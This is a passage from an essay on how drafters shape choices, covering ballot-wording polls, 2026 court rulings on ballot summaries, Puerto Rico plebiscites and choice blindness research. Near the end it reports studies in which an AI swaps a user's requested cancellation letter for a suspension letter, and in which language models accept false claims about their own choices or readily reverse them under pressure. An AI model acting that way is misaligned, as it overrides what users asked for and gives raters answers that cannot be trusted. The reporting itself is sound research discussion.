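| ICM, May 2015 | 18 points | 10 points |
| ComRes, June 2015 | 27 points | 18 points |

A lead falls by 8 points if only 4 people in every 100 switch sides, so the effect is smaller than it may seem. The polls were also imprecise because each company had split its sample in two. If about 500 people answered each version, the margin of error on the change in the lead would be roughly 11 points. Neither poll alone would then be enough to rule out chance, though the two together just about would be.

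The polls are not enough to conclude that the Commission's change decided the June 2016 referendum, even though Leave won by less than 4 points. The companies took them a year before the vote, when most people were paying little attention to the EU, and by the end few measures had received as much publicity as this one. If campaigns shrink wording effects, as they seem to have done in California, the effect in 2016 was probably much smaller than 8 points. But Number Cruncher Politics pointed out at the time that the new answers would affect the names of the campaigns and might change the campaigns themselves. Nobody polled on that possibility, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

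The polls show that two reasonable questions got different answers, but not which question was the fair one. Armstrong, a professor of European law at Cambridge, thought the Commission had made matters worse, because "remain" was fairly clear but "leave" could mean either a clean break or a negotiated withdrawal after which many EU rules would still apply. A voter who wanted a clean break might get a negotiated withdrawal instead. Armstrong saw merit in keeping "Yes" and "No" because Britain was already a member, and the real choice was whether that should continue.

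This is partly a disagreement about what neutrality means. The Commission wanted the question to treat both outcomes alike, while Armstrong suggested that a question might properly start from the existing situation and put some burden on those who want to change it. But the complaint about "leave" concerns how an option is defined, which balanced phrasing cannot fix. Defining the options has caused much more trouble in Puerto Rico's votes on its political status.

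### Asking a judge to review the wording

American states usually leave the checking of ballot wording to the courts, which act only when someone sues. Four disputes over measures intended for the November 2026 ballot show how much the result depends on the state.

| Measure | Who wrote the text | Standard | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 39 (voter identification) | Attorney general | True and impartial, but challengers need clear and convincing proof of a violation | Left the text alone |
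| Massachusetts, income tax cut | Attorney general | A "fair, concise summary" | Kept the measure off the ballot |
| Missouri, Amendment 3 (abortion) | Legislators, then the secretary of state | Sufficient and fair | Wrote a new text |
| Arizona, Proposition 212 (school vouchers) | A committee of legislators | An "impartial analysis" | Voided the text |

#### California: a true description that opponents call slanted

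Proposition 39 would have required Californians to show government identification when voting in person, or give the last four digits of an ID number when voting by mail. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, wrote the official description. While Republican-backed campaigners were collecting signatures, it read "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements." In July 2026, after the measure qualified for the ballot, Bonta changed it to "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification." KPBS's *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (2026) quotes a leading supporter, who accused Bonta of trying to "rig" the vote.

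The supporters asked a court to restore the earlier text or at least remove the words about prohibiting citizens from voting. They argued that the measure only set rules for which ballots to count, and that the new text played down the measure's provisions on checking citizenship. In *Californians for Voter ID, Yes on 39, et al. vs Weber* (2026), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge rejected both arguments. The judge found the description accurate because a citizen whose ballot goes uncounted has not really voted, and ruled that Bonta could leave out duties that election officials already had under existing law.

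The judge gave little weight to the difference between the two versions. State law allows the ballot text to differ from the text used to collect signatures, and precedent gives the attorney general "considerable latitude." The judge wrote that if the supporters disliked the "prohibitive framing," they were really objecting to the measure itself.

That last point is hard to accept. The same office had earlier described the measure as establishing requirements, and no one suggests that description was false. A rule that requires identification to vote also bars people from voting without it, just as joining the euro also meant giving up the pound. California law requires the description to be impartial as well as true, and a court that looks mainly at accuracy will allow the kind of influence the survey experiments measured.

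There is a reasonable case for the judge's restraint, however, because any measure can be described in many ways and none is obviously neutral. If judges had to replace an accurate text whenever someone suggested a fairer one, they would become the drafters. California's courts have been cautious for some time. In 2017, a judge ordered a new description for an initiative to repeal the state's gas tax, but an appeals court overturned the order.

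Voters rejected Proposition 39 (Lathan, *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal*, 2026). With 49 percent of the vote counted, 60 percent was against it, according to the ACLU of Northern California, which opposed the measure (*California Voters Reject MAGA-backed Proposition 39*, 2026). For the measure to pass at that margin, the earlier wording would have had to move more than 10 voters in every 100 from no to yes. That is more than Barber and colleagues found in surveys, and both parties had fought over the measure in public. Bonta's text therefore probably didn't decide the result, but nobody can check this by comparing the votes of Californians who read different descriptions, as was possible in Fresno.

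#### Massachusetts: a false statement and a severe remedy

Massachusetts voters were due to consider a cut in the state income tax from 5 to 4 percent. The measure would also have cut the tax on most long-term capital gains, the profits from selling things like shares and houses, because state law ties that rate to the rate on wages. But Attorney General Andrea Campbell's summary said the cut would apply to interest, dividends, and personal income "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income, such as wages and salaries." A reader would naturally conclude that the tax on capital gains would stay the same.

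Eight voters challenged the summary in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* (2026), and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that it was unfair. Under the court's standard, an error must be significantly misleading and likely to influence voters, but nobody has to prove that it would change the result. The judges reasoned that many voters would care whether a tax cut also covered capital gains, and they did not look for a measurement of the error's effect.

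Campbell's side and the measure's supporters argued that the effect on capital gains was indirect and that the summary did not need to cover every consequence. The judges accepted that a summary can leave things out, but said that whatever it includes must be accurate. They also considered whether the campaign might correct the mistake, as campaigns had in earlier cases. They thought that public debate could fill in an omission, but was unlikely to overcome a false statement in a summary that voters trust to be neutral. The measure's full text would not help either, because it didn't mention capital gains.

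This limits the lesson from Fresno. A campaign gives voters other information, but they still have to decide whom to believe, and an endorsement from a political group may do little to correct an error that carries the authority of the state.

The court had no power to order a new summary, and it refused to let Campbell write one voluntarily. More than 85,000 people had signed petition forms with the misleading text, so a correction would have cast doubt on their signatures. The measure could not go on the ballot. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Court Forces Tax-Cut Referendum Off Massachusetts Ballot* (2026), a poll of 500 registered voters that June had found 66 percent for the tax cut and 21 percent against.

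The remedy protects voters from approving something they have misunderstood, but it also gives a hostile attorney general an incentive to describe a popular proposal badly, because a bad enough summary could block it. In this case, the campaigners lost their measure because of a summary they did not write. There is no sign that Campbell intended this. She defended her summary in court, and the mistake hid a feature of the tax cut that its opponents would have wanted to publicize.

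#### Missouri: judges as drafters

Missouri's courts can replace a bad ballot summary. In 2024, the state's voters added abortion rights to the constitution. Republican legislators then proposed Amendment 3, which would repeal those rights and allow abortion only in certain circumstances, and wrote the summary themselves. A judge struck down the summary in September 2025 as insufficient and unfair. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, also a Republican, wrote a revision that the judge accepted.

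An appeals court rejected the revision that December. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Missouri court orders new wording for ballot measure seeking to restrict abortion* (2025) reports that the judges found the revision "falsely implies" that the amendment would create new guarantees of access to care. They allowed the measure to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Missouri’s Abortion Rights Rollback Initiative Requires Revision* (2025), but wrote their own text for the November 2026 ballot. Their text began by saying that the measure would repeal the "2024 voter-approved Amendment providing reproductive healthcare rights."

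The difference matters because a voter who supports abortion rights might have approved Hoskins's version while intending to protect them. That vote would then count as support for a proposal the voter opposed. The judges' text makes this mistake much less likely, but it can also influence voters. It names the existing rights and reminds readers that voters approved them, and Barber and colleagues' results suggest that drawing attention to the status quo on such issues can move several percent of the vote. To be accurate, the judges had to mention the repeal, but they could choose whether to describe the existing amendment as "voter-approved."

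Judges had stepped in before. The previous secretary of state, Jay Ashcroft, wrote in his summary of the proposed 2024 abortion-rights amendment that it would allow "dangerous and unregulated abortions until live birth." An appeals court found the summary politically partisan and rewrote it, according to ABC News' *Missouri judge says abortion-rights measure summary penned by GOP official is misleading*. *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (Hancock, 2026) describes similar rulings on redistricting and other subjects, and reports that Republicans accuse the courts of overstepping their role.

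#### Arizona: a drafter with a rival measure

Proposition 212 was a citizens' initiative to restrict Arizona's school vouchers, which pay for private education with public money. Among other changes, it would have excluded families earning $150,000 or more a year. The Legislative Council, a committee of state legislators, had to write an analysis of it for the state's voter pamphlet.

The legislature had also proposed its own education measure for the same election. The lawsuit, *Verified Complaint for Special Action, Mandamus, and Injunctive Relief* (2026), accused the Council of using its analyses to favor the legislature's measure over the citizens'. Arizona law requires the Council to be impartial. The state's supreme court found that it had not been and voided its text as argumentative and non-neutral, according to Riley and Fischer (2026) in *AZ court voids vouchers ballot explanation;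 signature validity still being weighed*.

California law also requires impartiality, but the judge there gave the attorney general wide latitude. Such a requirement can let a court reject text that contains no false statements, though much then depends on what sounds argumentative to the judges. Arizona's supreme court had upheld the Council's analysis of an abortion-rights initiative in 2024, finding that it substantially complied with the law (Snell & Wilmer, *Arizona High Court Explains Decision Affirming Legislative Council’s Publicity Pamphlet Summary*, 2025). Less than a week after the voucher ruling, a divided court declined to make Secretary of State Adrian Fontes rewrite the ballot description of a measure on election rules (Fischer, *Court OKs ballot language on election law initiative*, 2026).

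Proposition 212 never reached the voters. Its supporters submitted 421,451 signatures and needed 255,949 valid ones. On August 18, the chief justice ruled on how officials should handle signatures from people who had signed more than once, and the ruling left too few valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

### Giving the job to someone else

Courts review only the texts that someone has the money and time to challenge, and they often have only days to decide before the state prints its materials. They also have little evidence beyond their own reading. None of these four rulings was based on an experiment in which voters read the competing descriptions, though such a test would cost little compared with a statewide campaign.

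Another approach is to change who writes the text. Some states give the job to nonpartisan officials or boards, while others let a measure's supporters write their own title and summary, which only reverses the likely bias. California Republicans have tried and failed to give the job to the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told KPBS that a party with a legislative majority has little reason to give up an arrangement that may benefit it, and that the change might require an initiative. Under current rules, the attorney general would also write that initiative's title and summary.

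## Choosing the options: Puerto Rico's votes on its political status

In the disputes over ballot wording, officials only described proposals that were already set. In Puerto Rico, governments have also decided which proposals voters could choose from and how to define each one.

Puerto Rico is a United States territory. Its people are American citizens and live under federal law, but they can't vote for president and have only a nonvoting delegate in Congress. They pay no federal income tax on what they earn on the island. The island's 1952 constitution named this arrangement *Estado Libre Asociado*, or Commonwealth in English. The Popular Democratic Party supports Commonwealth, often a version with more local powers. The New Progressive Party wants statehood, and the Puerto Rican Independence Party wants independence. A fourth option, free association, would make Puerto Rico a sovereign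 nation tied to the United States by treaty.

Only Congress can change the island's status, so these votes, known as plebiscites, are not binding. They matter as evidence of what Puerto Ricans want. New Progressive governments organized all six of the votes below, according to *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites* (Pantojas-García, 2026). The article rejects the party's claim to a mandate for statehood.

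| Year | Who defined the options | Options | Turnout | Blank or void | Result, as a share of all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Each party defined its own | Statehood, Commonwealth, independence | 73.5% | 0.6% | Commonwealth 48.6%, statehood 46.3%, independence 4.4% |
| 1998 | New Progressive legislature, following a bill in Congress | Statehood, "territorial" Commonwealth, free association, independence, none of the above | 71.3% | 0.3% | None of the above 50.3%, statehood 46.5% |
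| 2012, question 1 | New Progressive legislature | Keep the present territorial status: yes or no | About 77% | 4.3% | No 51.7%, yes 44.1% |
| 2012, question 2 | New Progressive legislature | Statehood, "sovereign free associated state," independence | About 77% | 27.4% | Statehood 44.4%, free associated state 24.2%, independence 4.0% |
| 2017 | New Progressive legislature | Statehood, free association or independence, current territorial status | 23% | Opponents mostly stayed home | Statehood 97% (of valid votes) |
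| 2020 | New Progressive government | Statehood: yes or no | 54.7% | About 3% | Yes 50.8% |
| 2024 | New Progressive government, using definitions from a bill in Congress | Statehood, free association, independence | 64.6% | At least 15% | Statehood 48–49%, free association 25%, independence 10% |

### 1998: a definition that its supporters rejected

In 1993, the Popular Democrats wrote a generous definition of Commonwealth that included "irrevocable" American citizenship and "fiscal autonomy." *Political Status of Puerto Rico* (Bea and Garrett, 2010) notes that this definition arguably went beyond the existing relationship. Commonwealth narrowly beat statehood. Puerto Rico's legislature then asked Congress whether this version was viable, and a House committee rejected it by 32 votes to 10.

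The New Progressives used that rejection to justify writing the definitions themselves. In the Puerto Rico Legislature's *Puerto Rico Political Status Plebiscite Act of 1998* (1998), they argued that voters should choose among "realistic and feasible petitions" rather than party wish lists. They based the options on a bill that the US House had passed by a single vote. They also dropped the familiar names, so voters saw numbered paragraphs instead of "statehood" or "Commonwealth."

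The Commonwealth paragraph described a government "limited to matters of a strict local order," under a Congress that could treat Puerto Rico differently from the states. Citizenship would be "statutory," resting on an ordinary law. The statehood paragraph offered permanent citizenship guaranteed by the Constitution. It did not mention that residents would have to start paying federal income tax, and the Commonwealth paragraph omitted their current exemption. The heading above all the options was a request for Congress to resolve the island's "present territorial problem," so supporters of Commonwealth had to support a petition that called the existing arrangement a problem.

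The Popular Democrats refused to support this definition and campaigned for "none of the above," which won with 787,900 votes. The official version of Commonwealth got 993 votes, compared with 826,326 for the party's own version five years earlier.

The election commission certified "none of the above" as the winner. Governor Pedro Rosselló, of the New Progressive Party, argued that it was not a political status and that statehood had therefore won. Statehood did get 94.1 percent of the votes for the four defined options. But as the website Elections in Puerto Rico points out, Rosselló's own party had put "none of the above" in the law as a valid choice.

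It is harder to say what those 787,900 people wanted. About as many people voted for Commonwealth in 1993, which suggests that many were the same people. *Puerto Rico's future as state remains fuzzy* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1998) quotes one of them as saying, "I believe in the system we have now." The pollster John Zogby, quoted in Puerto Rico Report (2004), found so much protest and confusion that he thought the vote shouldn't count. In *The Results of the 1998 Puerto Rico Plebiscite*, Young and Miller (1999), the leaders of the responsible House committee, considered any interpretation speculative. They noted that the definition the Popular Democrats preferred contained principles the committee had already rejected.

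The New Progressives had a reasonable argument for limiting the ballot to options that Congress might grant. An impossible option may mislead the voters who choose it, and their votes give Congress little guidance. White House task forces under presidents of both parties have concluded that enhanced Commonwealth would be unconstitutional. But the existing Commonwealth was possible, and most of its supporters refused to vote for the official description of it. An impartial drafter could have stated both Congress's power over the island and the tax exemption.

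### 2012: one vote, two statehood percentages

The 2012 ballot first asked whether Puerto Rico should keep its "present form of territorial status." It then asked all voters, whatever their first answer, to choose among three alternatives, which did not include Commonwealth. According to a statement on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, the Popular Democrats' objections included that the ballot's structure was biased and that it described Commonwealth unfairly. The party told its supporters to leave the second question blank.

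The official count, in Elections in Puerto Rico's *November 6, 2012 Political Status Plebiscite Canvass*, shows how much depends on those blank answers.

| Ballots included in the total | Statehood votes | Total | Statehood share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers only | 834,191 | 1,363,854 | 61.2% |
| Valid and blank answers | 834,191 | 1,862,458 | 44.8% |
| All ballots, including void ones | 834,191 | 1,879,202 | 44.4% |

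The election commission reported that statehood won 61.2 percent. The Popular Democrats won control of the legislature in the same election, and the new legislature passed a resolution that put statehood at 44.4 percent and called the result inconclusive. Both figures are correct. The commission's figure is statehood's share among people who chose an option, and the legislature's is its share among everyone who voted. About one in five of the people who left the question blank would have had to choose statehood for it to win a majority of the valid and blank answers combined.

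We can't tell from either percentage whether most voters preferred statehood to the status quo. On the first question, 828,077 people voted to keep the present status, far more than the 498,604 who left the second question blank. Even if every blank or void answer to the second question came from these people, almost 313,000 of them must have chosen one of the three alternatives, probably as a second choice.

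A two-part ballot can also change which option wins, even if voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose that 46 of every 100 voters most want the status quo, 36 want statehood and 18 want something else. If all the options are on one list, the status quo gets the most votes. If the ballot has two parts, voters reject the status quo on the first question by 54 to 46. Its supporters then leave the second question blank, and statehood wins with 36 of the 54 valid votes, or two-thirds.

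There is a good case for asking the first question separately, because on a single list the status quo could win even if most people wanted a change. The US House had passed a similar two-step plan in 2010, but only after members added Commonwealth to the second vote. The New Progressives adopted the two steps but left Commonwealth out of the second.

Free association got 4,536 votes in 1998 and 454,768 in 2012, probably partly because of the missing option. Its new Spanish name, *Estado Libre Asociado Soberano*, may also have helped, since it is the Commonwealth's own name with "sovereign" added. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico’s Political Status and the 2012 Plebiscite*, the law suggests that this language came from the Popular Democrats' platform, but some in the party dispute that.

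### Did the options change what people wanted?

The list of options could have produced all these results just by limiting what people could express. A Commonwealth supporter who finds no acceptable version of it on the ballot has to protest, abstain or choose something else, but may still want what they wanted before. The veto test becomes circular only if the list changes the preference itself. Laboratory experiments have found two ways this can happen.

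The first is the attraction effect. Suppose one apartment is cheap but far from work, and another is close but expensive. A landlord adds a third, which is as far away as the cheap one and costs slightly more. Nobody should choose it over the cheap apartment, but its presence can make the cheap apartment more popular relative to the close one. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated the effect with choices among products such as cars, beers and restaurants. If people followed a fixed ranking, adding an option could take votes from the others but could never increase the votes for any of them.

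The second is the compromise effect. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found that a product tends to gain buyers when a new option makes it the middle one. He argued that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can most easily justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify. He also found that the attraction effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to explain their choices to others.

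These effects may not extend far beyond the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the attraction effect typically appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, such as its quality rating and price. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. In a reply, *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014), Huber, Payne and Puto agreed that the effect has limits and said it is unlikely when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that one option is better than another. Puerto Ricans have strong preferences about status, the main issue dividing their political parties, and the ballots described the options in paragraphs of legal prose.

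The 1998 vote offers a rough test of the attraction effect. On the points the paragraphs mentioned, such as citizenship and representation in Congress, the official version of Commonwealth looked worse than statehood in almost every way. If it had worked like the third apartment, statehood should have gained support. Statehood's share of the ballots barely changed, from 46.3 percent in 1993 to 46.5 percent in 1998. A fall in support for other reasons could have hidden an attraction effect, but there is no sign of one in the result.

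The new name and the missing Commonwealth option are simpler explanations for the success of free association in 2012 than the compromise effect. Free association lies between statehood and independence, so the effect could have helped it, but it was also a middle option in 1998, when almost nobody chose it.

Apart from the 2017 vote, statehood's share of all ballots cast stayed between 44 and 51 percent across five votes with very different options. The biggest changes were among the other voters, who chose Commonwealth in 1993, "none of the above" in 1998, and either free association or a blank answer in 2012. We would expect this if the lists of options mostly limited what people could express.

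But public opinion also changed. In 1967, Commonwealth won a plebiscite with 60 percent of the vote. In 2024, after a debt crisis and a devastating hurricane, the Independence Party's candidate for governor, running in alliance with another party, came second with 30.8 percent. The New Progressives did not choose the candidates in that race, so their design of the plebiscite can't easily explain the result. Support for independence also rose in the plebiscites, from 4.4 percent in 1993 to about 10 percent in 2024, but some of that increase may have come from people who would have chosen Commonwealth if it had been an option.

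Comparing the votes cannot separate these causes, because the options, their definitions, the parties' advice and the turnout all changed from one vote to the next, and only some of the votes coincided with a general election. Even statehood's steady share of the vote could hide gains among some voters and losses among others.

An experiment could better show whether the list of options on a ballot changes people's preferences or only limits what they can express. Researchers could randomly assign people the 1993, 1998 or 2012 ballot, and then ask everyone the same question, such as whether they prefer statehood to the current status. The groups' answers should differ if the lists change preferences and be alike if they don't.

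### What protest votes reveal

In 2020, voters could only accept or reject statehood. Among valid votes, 52.5 percent said yes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Political Status of Puerto Rico*. The "no" voters included supporters of independence, free association and Commonwealth. Some "yes" voters may have preferred an enhanced Commonwealth but thought statehood better than the status quo. Likewise, the ratifier in the agenda-setter model accepts 0.6 although it prefers 0.3.

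"None of the above" lets voters object to the list of options itself. Voters have to mark it, and it counts toward the total, so a protest is hard to mistake for carelessness. Because those votes counted in 1998, the drafter could not present statehood's 46.5 percent as a majority. But the result does not show which option was missing, or whether everyone who chose "none of the above" wanted the same one.

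Blank ballots are harder to interpret, but few voters cast them when the options included "none of the above," a plain "no," or a version of Commonwealth that its supporters accepted. Many voters gave no answer when none of these was offered, in the second question of 2012 and again in 2024, and opposition parties encouraged them to leave it blank.

The same people answered both questions in 2012, so the rates of blank answers can be compared. The first question was left blank by 3.6 percent of voters and the second by 26.5 percent. If the first figure is a fair measure of ordinary carelessness or indifference, something about the second question led about 430,000 more people to leave it blank. Some voters wrote a protest on the ballot, according to Latino Decisions' *The Results of the 2012 Plebiscite on Puerto Rico’s Political Status*. Others may have had no preference among the three alternatives,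 and the Congressional Research Service warns that the intent behind any one blank answer is unclear.

A boycott is the hardest to interpret, because people who refuse to vote look the same as people who don't care. The 2017 ballot did include the current status, but called it "territorial," which the Puerto Rico Legislature (2017) described in the plebiscite law as a euphemism for "colonial." Opposition parties urged their supporters to stay home. Turnout was 23 percent, compared with more than 70 percent in 1993 and 1998, when there was also no general election on the same day. Statehood's share of the vote rose to 97 percent, but the number of votes for it fell from 834,191 in 2012 to 508,862.

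## Defending a choice one did not make: the choice blindness experiments

The Puerto Ricans who left their ballots blank in protest could see that the option they wanted was missing. A ratifier won't protest a draft's departure from what they asked for if they don't notice it. Psychologists study a similar failure in choice blindness experiments. Participants choose between two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps the one they chose for the one they rejected. Many then give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected.

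The experiments are relevant to an obvious improvement to the veto test, asking ratifiers why they approve, since someone who can explain in detail why they want a proposal presumably does want it.

### Switching a photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the person pointed, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid over the card hidden behind the chosen one, covering the chosen photograph with a sleeve. The person picked up the photograph of the face they had rejected and explained why they preferred it.

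People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 percent, when they happened. The experimenters then asked increasingly pointed questions and finally revealed the trick, but detection reached only 26 percent even by the most generous count. Switches between faces that looked very different were no easier to notice. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would notice if someone did this to them.

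Independent raters found the explanations for switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants must have invented their reasons on the spot, for example when they said they had chosen a woman for her dark hair but the woman they had chosen was blond. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

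### Switching moral and political opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions, which most people probably care about more than which of two strangers is more attractive. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

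Some of the statements were on a slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered a new set of statements, some with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

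Participants caught slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one. Raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations and judged where each speaker stood on the scale. By their ratings, 53 percent of participants argued unequivocally against their own original opinion at least once. When participants missed a reversal, the ratings matched the false position (a correlation of 0.71) at least as closely as they matched the true position for unaltered answers (0.59). The explanations therefore didn't help distinguish real opinions from switched ones.

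In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether switched opinions could change votes. Late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked people how they intended to vote and what they thought about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favored the other side and stuck it over the first. These people corrected only 22 percent of the switched answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92 percent accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

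Their voting intentions moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a group whose answers had not been switched. Hall and colleagues report that 48 percent were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. Only 10 percent moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, while another 19 percent became undecided.

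Even this smaller effect did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test run before the country's 2015 presidential runoff. In Buenos Aires, 56 people missed 60 percent of the switches, but nobody who favored a candidate changed their vote. Online, people missed 55 percent of 4,848 switches, and 5 percent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of a comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people in the street experiment said that the questions had not covered what mattered to them, or that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side.

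A voter can therefore accept a false record of their views on several policies and still vote as planned, because the vote also depends on loyalty and trust. Approving a single proposal is usually more like answering one of the policy questions than choosing a president, so the Argentine result is only limited reassurance for people who ratify proposals.

### How long a switched opinion lasts

A switched answer would matter less if people soon returned to their old view. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested whether they do, with 140 and 232 people on a Swedish university campus. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. The program then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale.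 Half only had to read each answer aloud, while the others also had to explain it. Everyone rated the same statements a few minutes later and again after about a week.

Participants accepted about half of the switched answers. The table gives the share of later answers on the opposite side of the scale from the original, with the first experiment listed before the second.

| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
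|---|---|---|
| Switched, and the person accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Switched, but the person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Never switched | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The first row probably overstates the effect, because people who miss a switch tend to have held a weaker view to begin with. A fairer comparison counts all the switched answers, including those that people corrected, since the program chose at random which ones to switch. After a week, the switched answers had moved about 5 points further than the others on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, and about 7 points further in the second. The effect is modest, but it came from a single exposure to a false record, with no argument from anyone else. It may not extend to every kind of choice. Strandberg and colleagues note that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations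 in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a short-term change in preferences for faces but none after a week.

Asking people for reasons may make the new opinion last longer. Among people who accepted a switch, those who had explained the switched answer were about 20 points from their original answer a week later, compared with about 10 points for those who had only read it aloud. But people who gave explanations also tended to correct slightly more switches, so the two groups may have accepted different kinds of answers. Across all the switched answers, explaining added only about 3 points of movement in the first few minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance in either experiment.

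### Switching the choices of people who rate AI answers

AI developers often train chatbots on human preferences. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people comparing answers this way would notice if someone switched their choices.

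Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them choose one answer from each of 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. People failed to report 182 of the 200 switches, or 91 percent.

One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star." A participant chose an answer explaining that people had come to associate Venus, which is bright in the morning sky, with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" about the brightness, although Wu points out that it had factual errors.

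This participant was not typical, since only 21 percent of the justifications clearly drew on the switched answer. Another 34.5 percent described the answer that the person had originally chosen, and 35.5 percent were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it." Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the switching, including nine who mentioned it only in a questionnaire afterwards. Many may also have had only weak preferences to begin with, since their choices agreed with the existing labels for these pairs 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

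#### False labels and the accuracy check

Wu then tested how false labels affect a reward model. Wu took a public set of about 160,000 labeled comparisons, separate from those made by the 50 participants, flipped some of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on comparisons it did not see in training. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The table shows the results for the smaller of Wu's two models.

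| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to the level of guessing | 44% |

Accuracy falls so little at first because a model trained on false labels gets some comparisons newly wrong and others newly right, and these changes partly cancel out. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers is more sensitive. It halved when Wu flipped 16 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

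Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less this selection improved the answers, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. With 50 percent of the labels flipped, the selection was no better than picking at random, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising.

The small fall in accuracy is partly reassuring, because a reward model can still learn a roughly correct ranking when a few labels are wrong at random. But people are more likely to miss a switch when their preference is weak, and these errors do more harm. When Wu flipped the closest 30 percent of comparisons, the models learned almost nothing useful, while flipping the clearest 30 percent did much less damage.

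In ordinary rating work, nobody switches the labels after people choose, so Wu's results do not show that existing training data is false. But if something did corrupt the labels, developers could not rely on the raters or the usual accuracy check to detect it.

Using AI models as raters would bring other problems. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six each accepted this false claim between 4 and 33 percent of the time. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and openly urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 percent of the time.

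### What a ratifier's reasons can show

Suppose parents ask a school committee for smaller classes. The committee sends back a proposal for a longer school day and describes it as what the parents requested. If the parents respond as many participants did in these experiments, some will approve the proposal and then argue sincerely for the longer day.

Here the drafter has misreported the parents' baseline preference to them. If that is why they approve, the result is manufactured agreement, because a false record gives them no better reason to want a longer day. The stronger version of the veto test also fails, because the parents compare the draft with what they now believe they wanted.

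Strandberg and colleagues don't regard people who respond this way as irrational, because they think people partly work out their opinions from what they have said and done before, and an answer sheet they have just filled in is normally good evidence of that. The resulting arguments may also be good, since a parent who defends the longer day may identify a real advantage. Reasons can therefore show that a proposal is defensible, but not whether the ratifier wanted it before the drafter got involved.

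*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) comes closest to testing an actual approval. People worked with an AI on a letter to cancel something. When the AI complied, 88 percent sent the cancellation letter. In another group of 60 people, the AI substituted a letter that asked only for a suspension. In that group, 87 percent sent a letter, but 45 of the 60 sent the suspension letter and only 7 sent a cancellation. Approval rates alone would have shown almost no difference between the two groups. However, the researchers asked about people's intentions only after they had sent the letter, so some may have understood the change and accepted it.

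People's reasons for approving a draft are more useful when someone compares them with the draft. In Wu's study, people reported only 9 percent of the switches, but in another 34.5 percent of cases they praised something in the answer they had first chosen. If parents approve the longer day and explain that children need more attention from their teacher, a reader might suspect that they had asked for something else.

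Asking people to recall what they first wanted is less dependable than keeping a copy of their original request. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that most participants could still reproduce their original rating of a face's likability, whether or not they had noticed the switch. This suggests that forgetting does not fully explain choice blindness. But in *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the experimenters then switched some of their answers. When people missed a switch, their later answers tended to move toward the false version.

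### When people are more likely to notice

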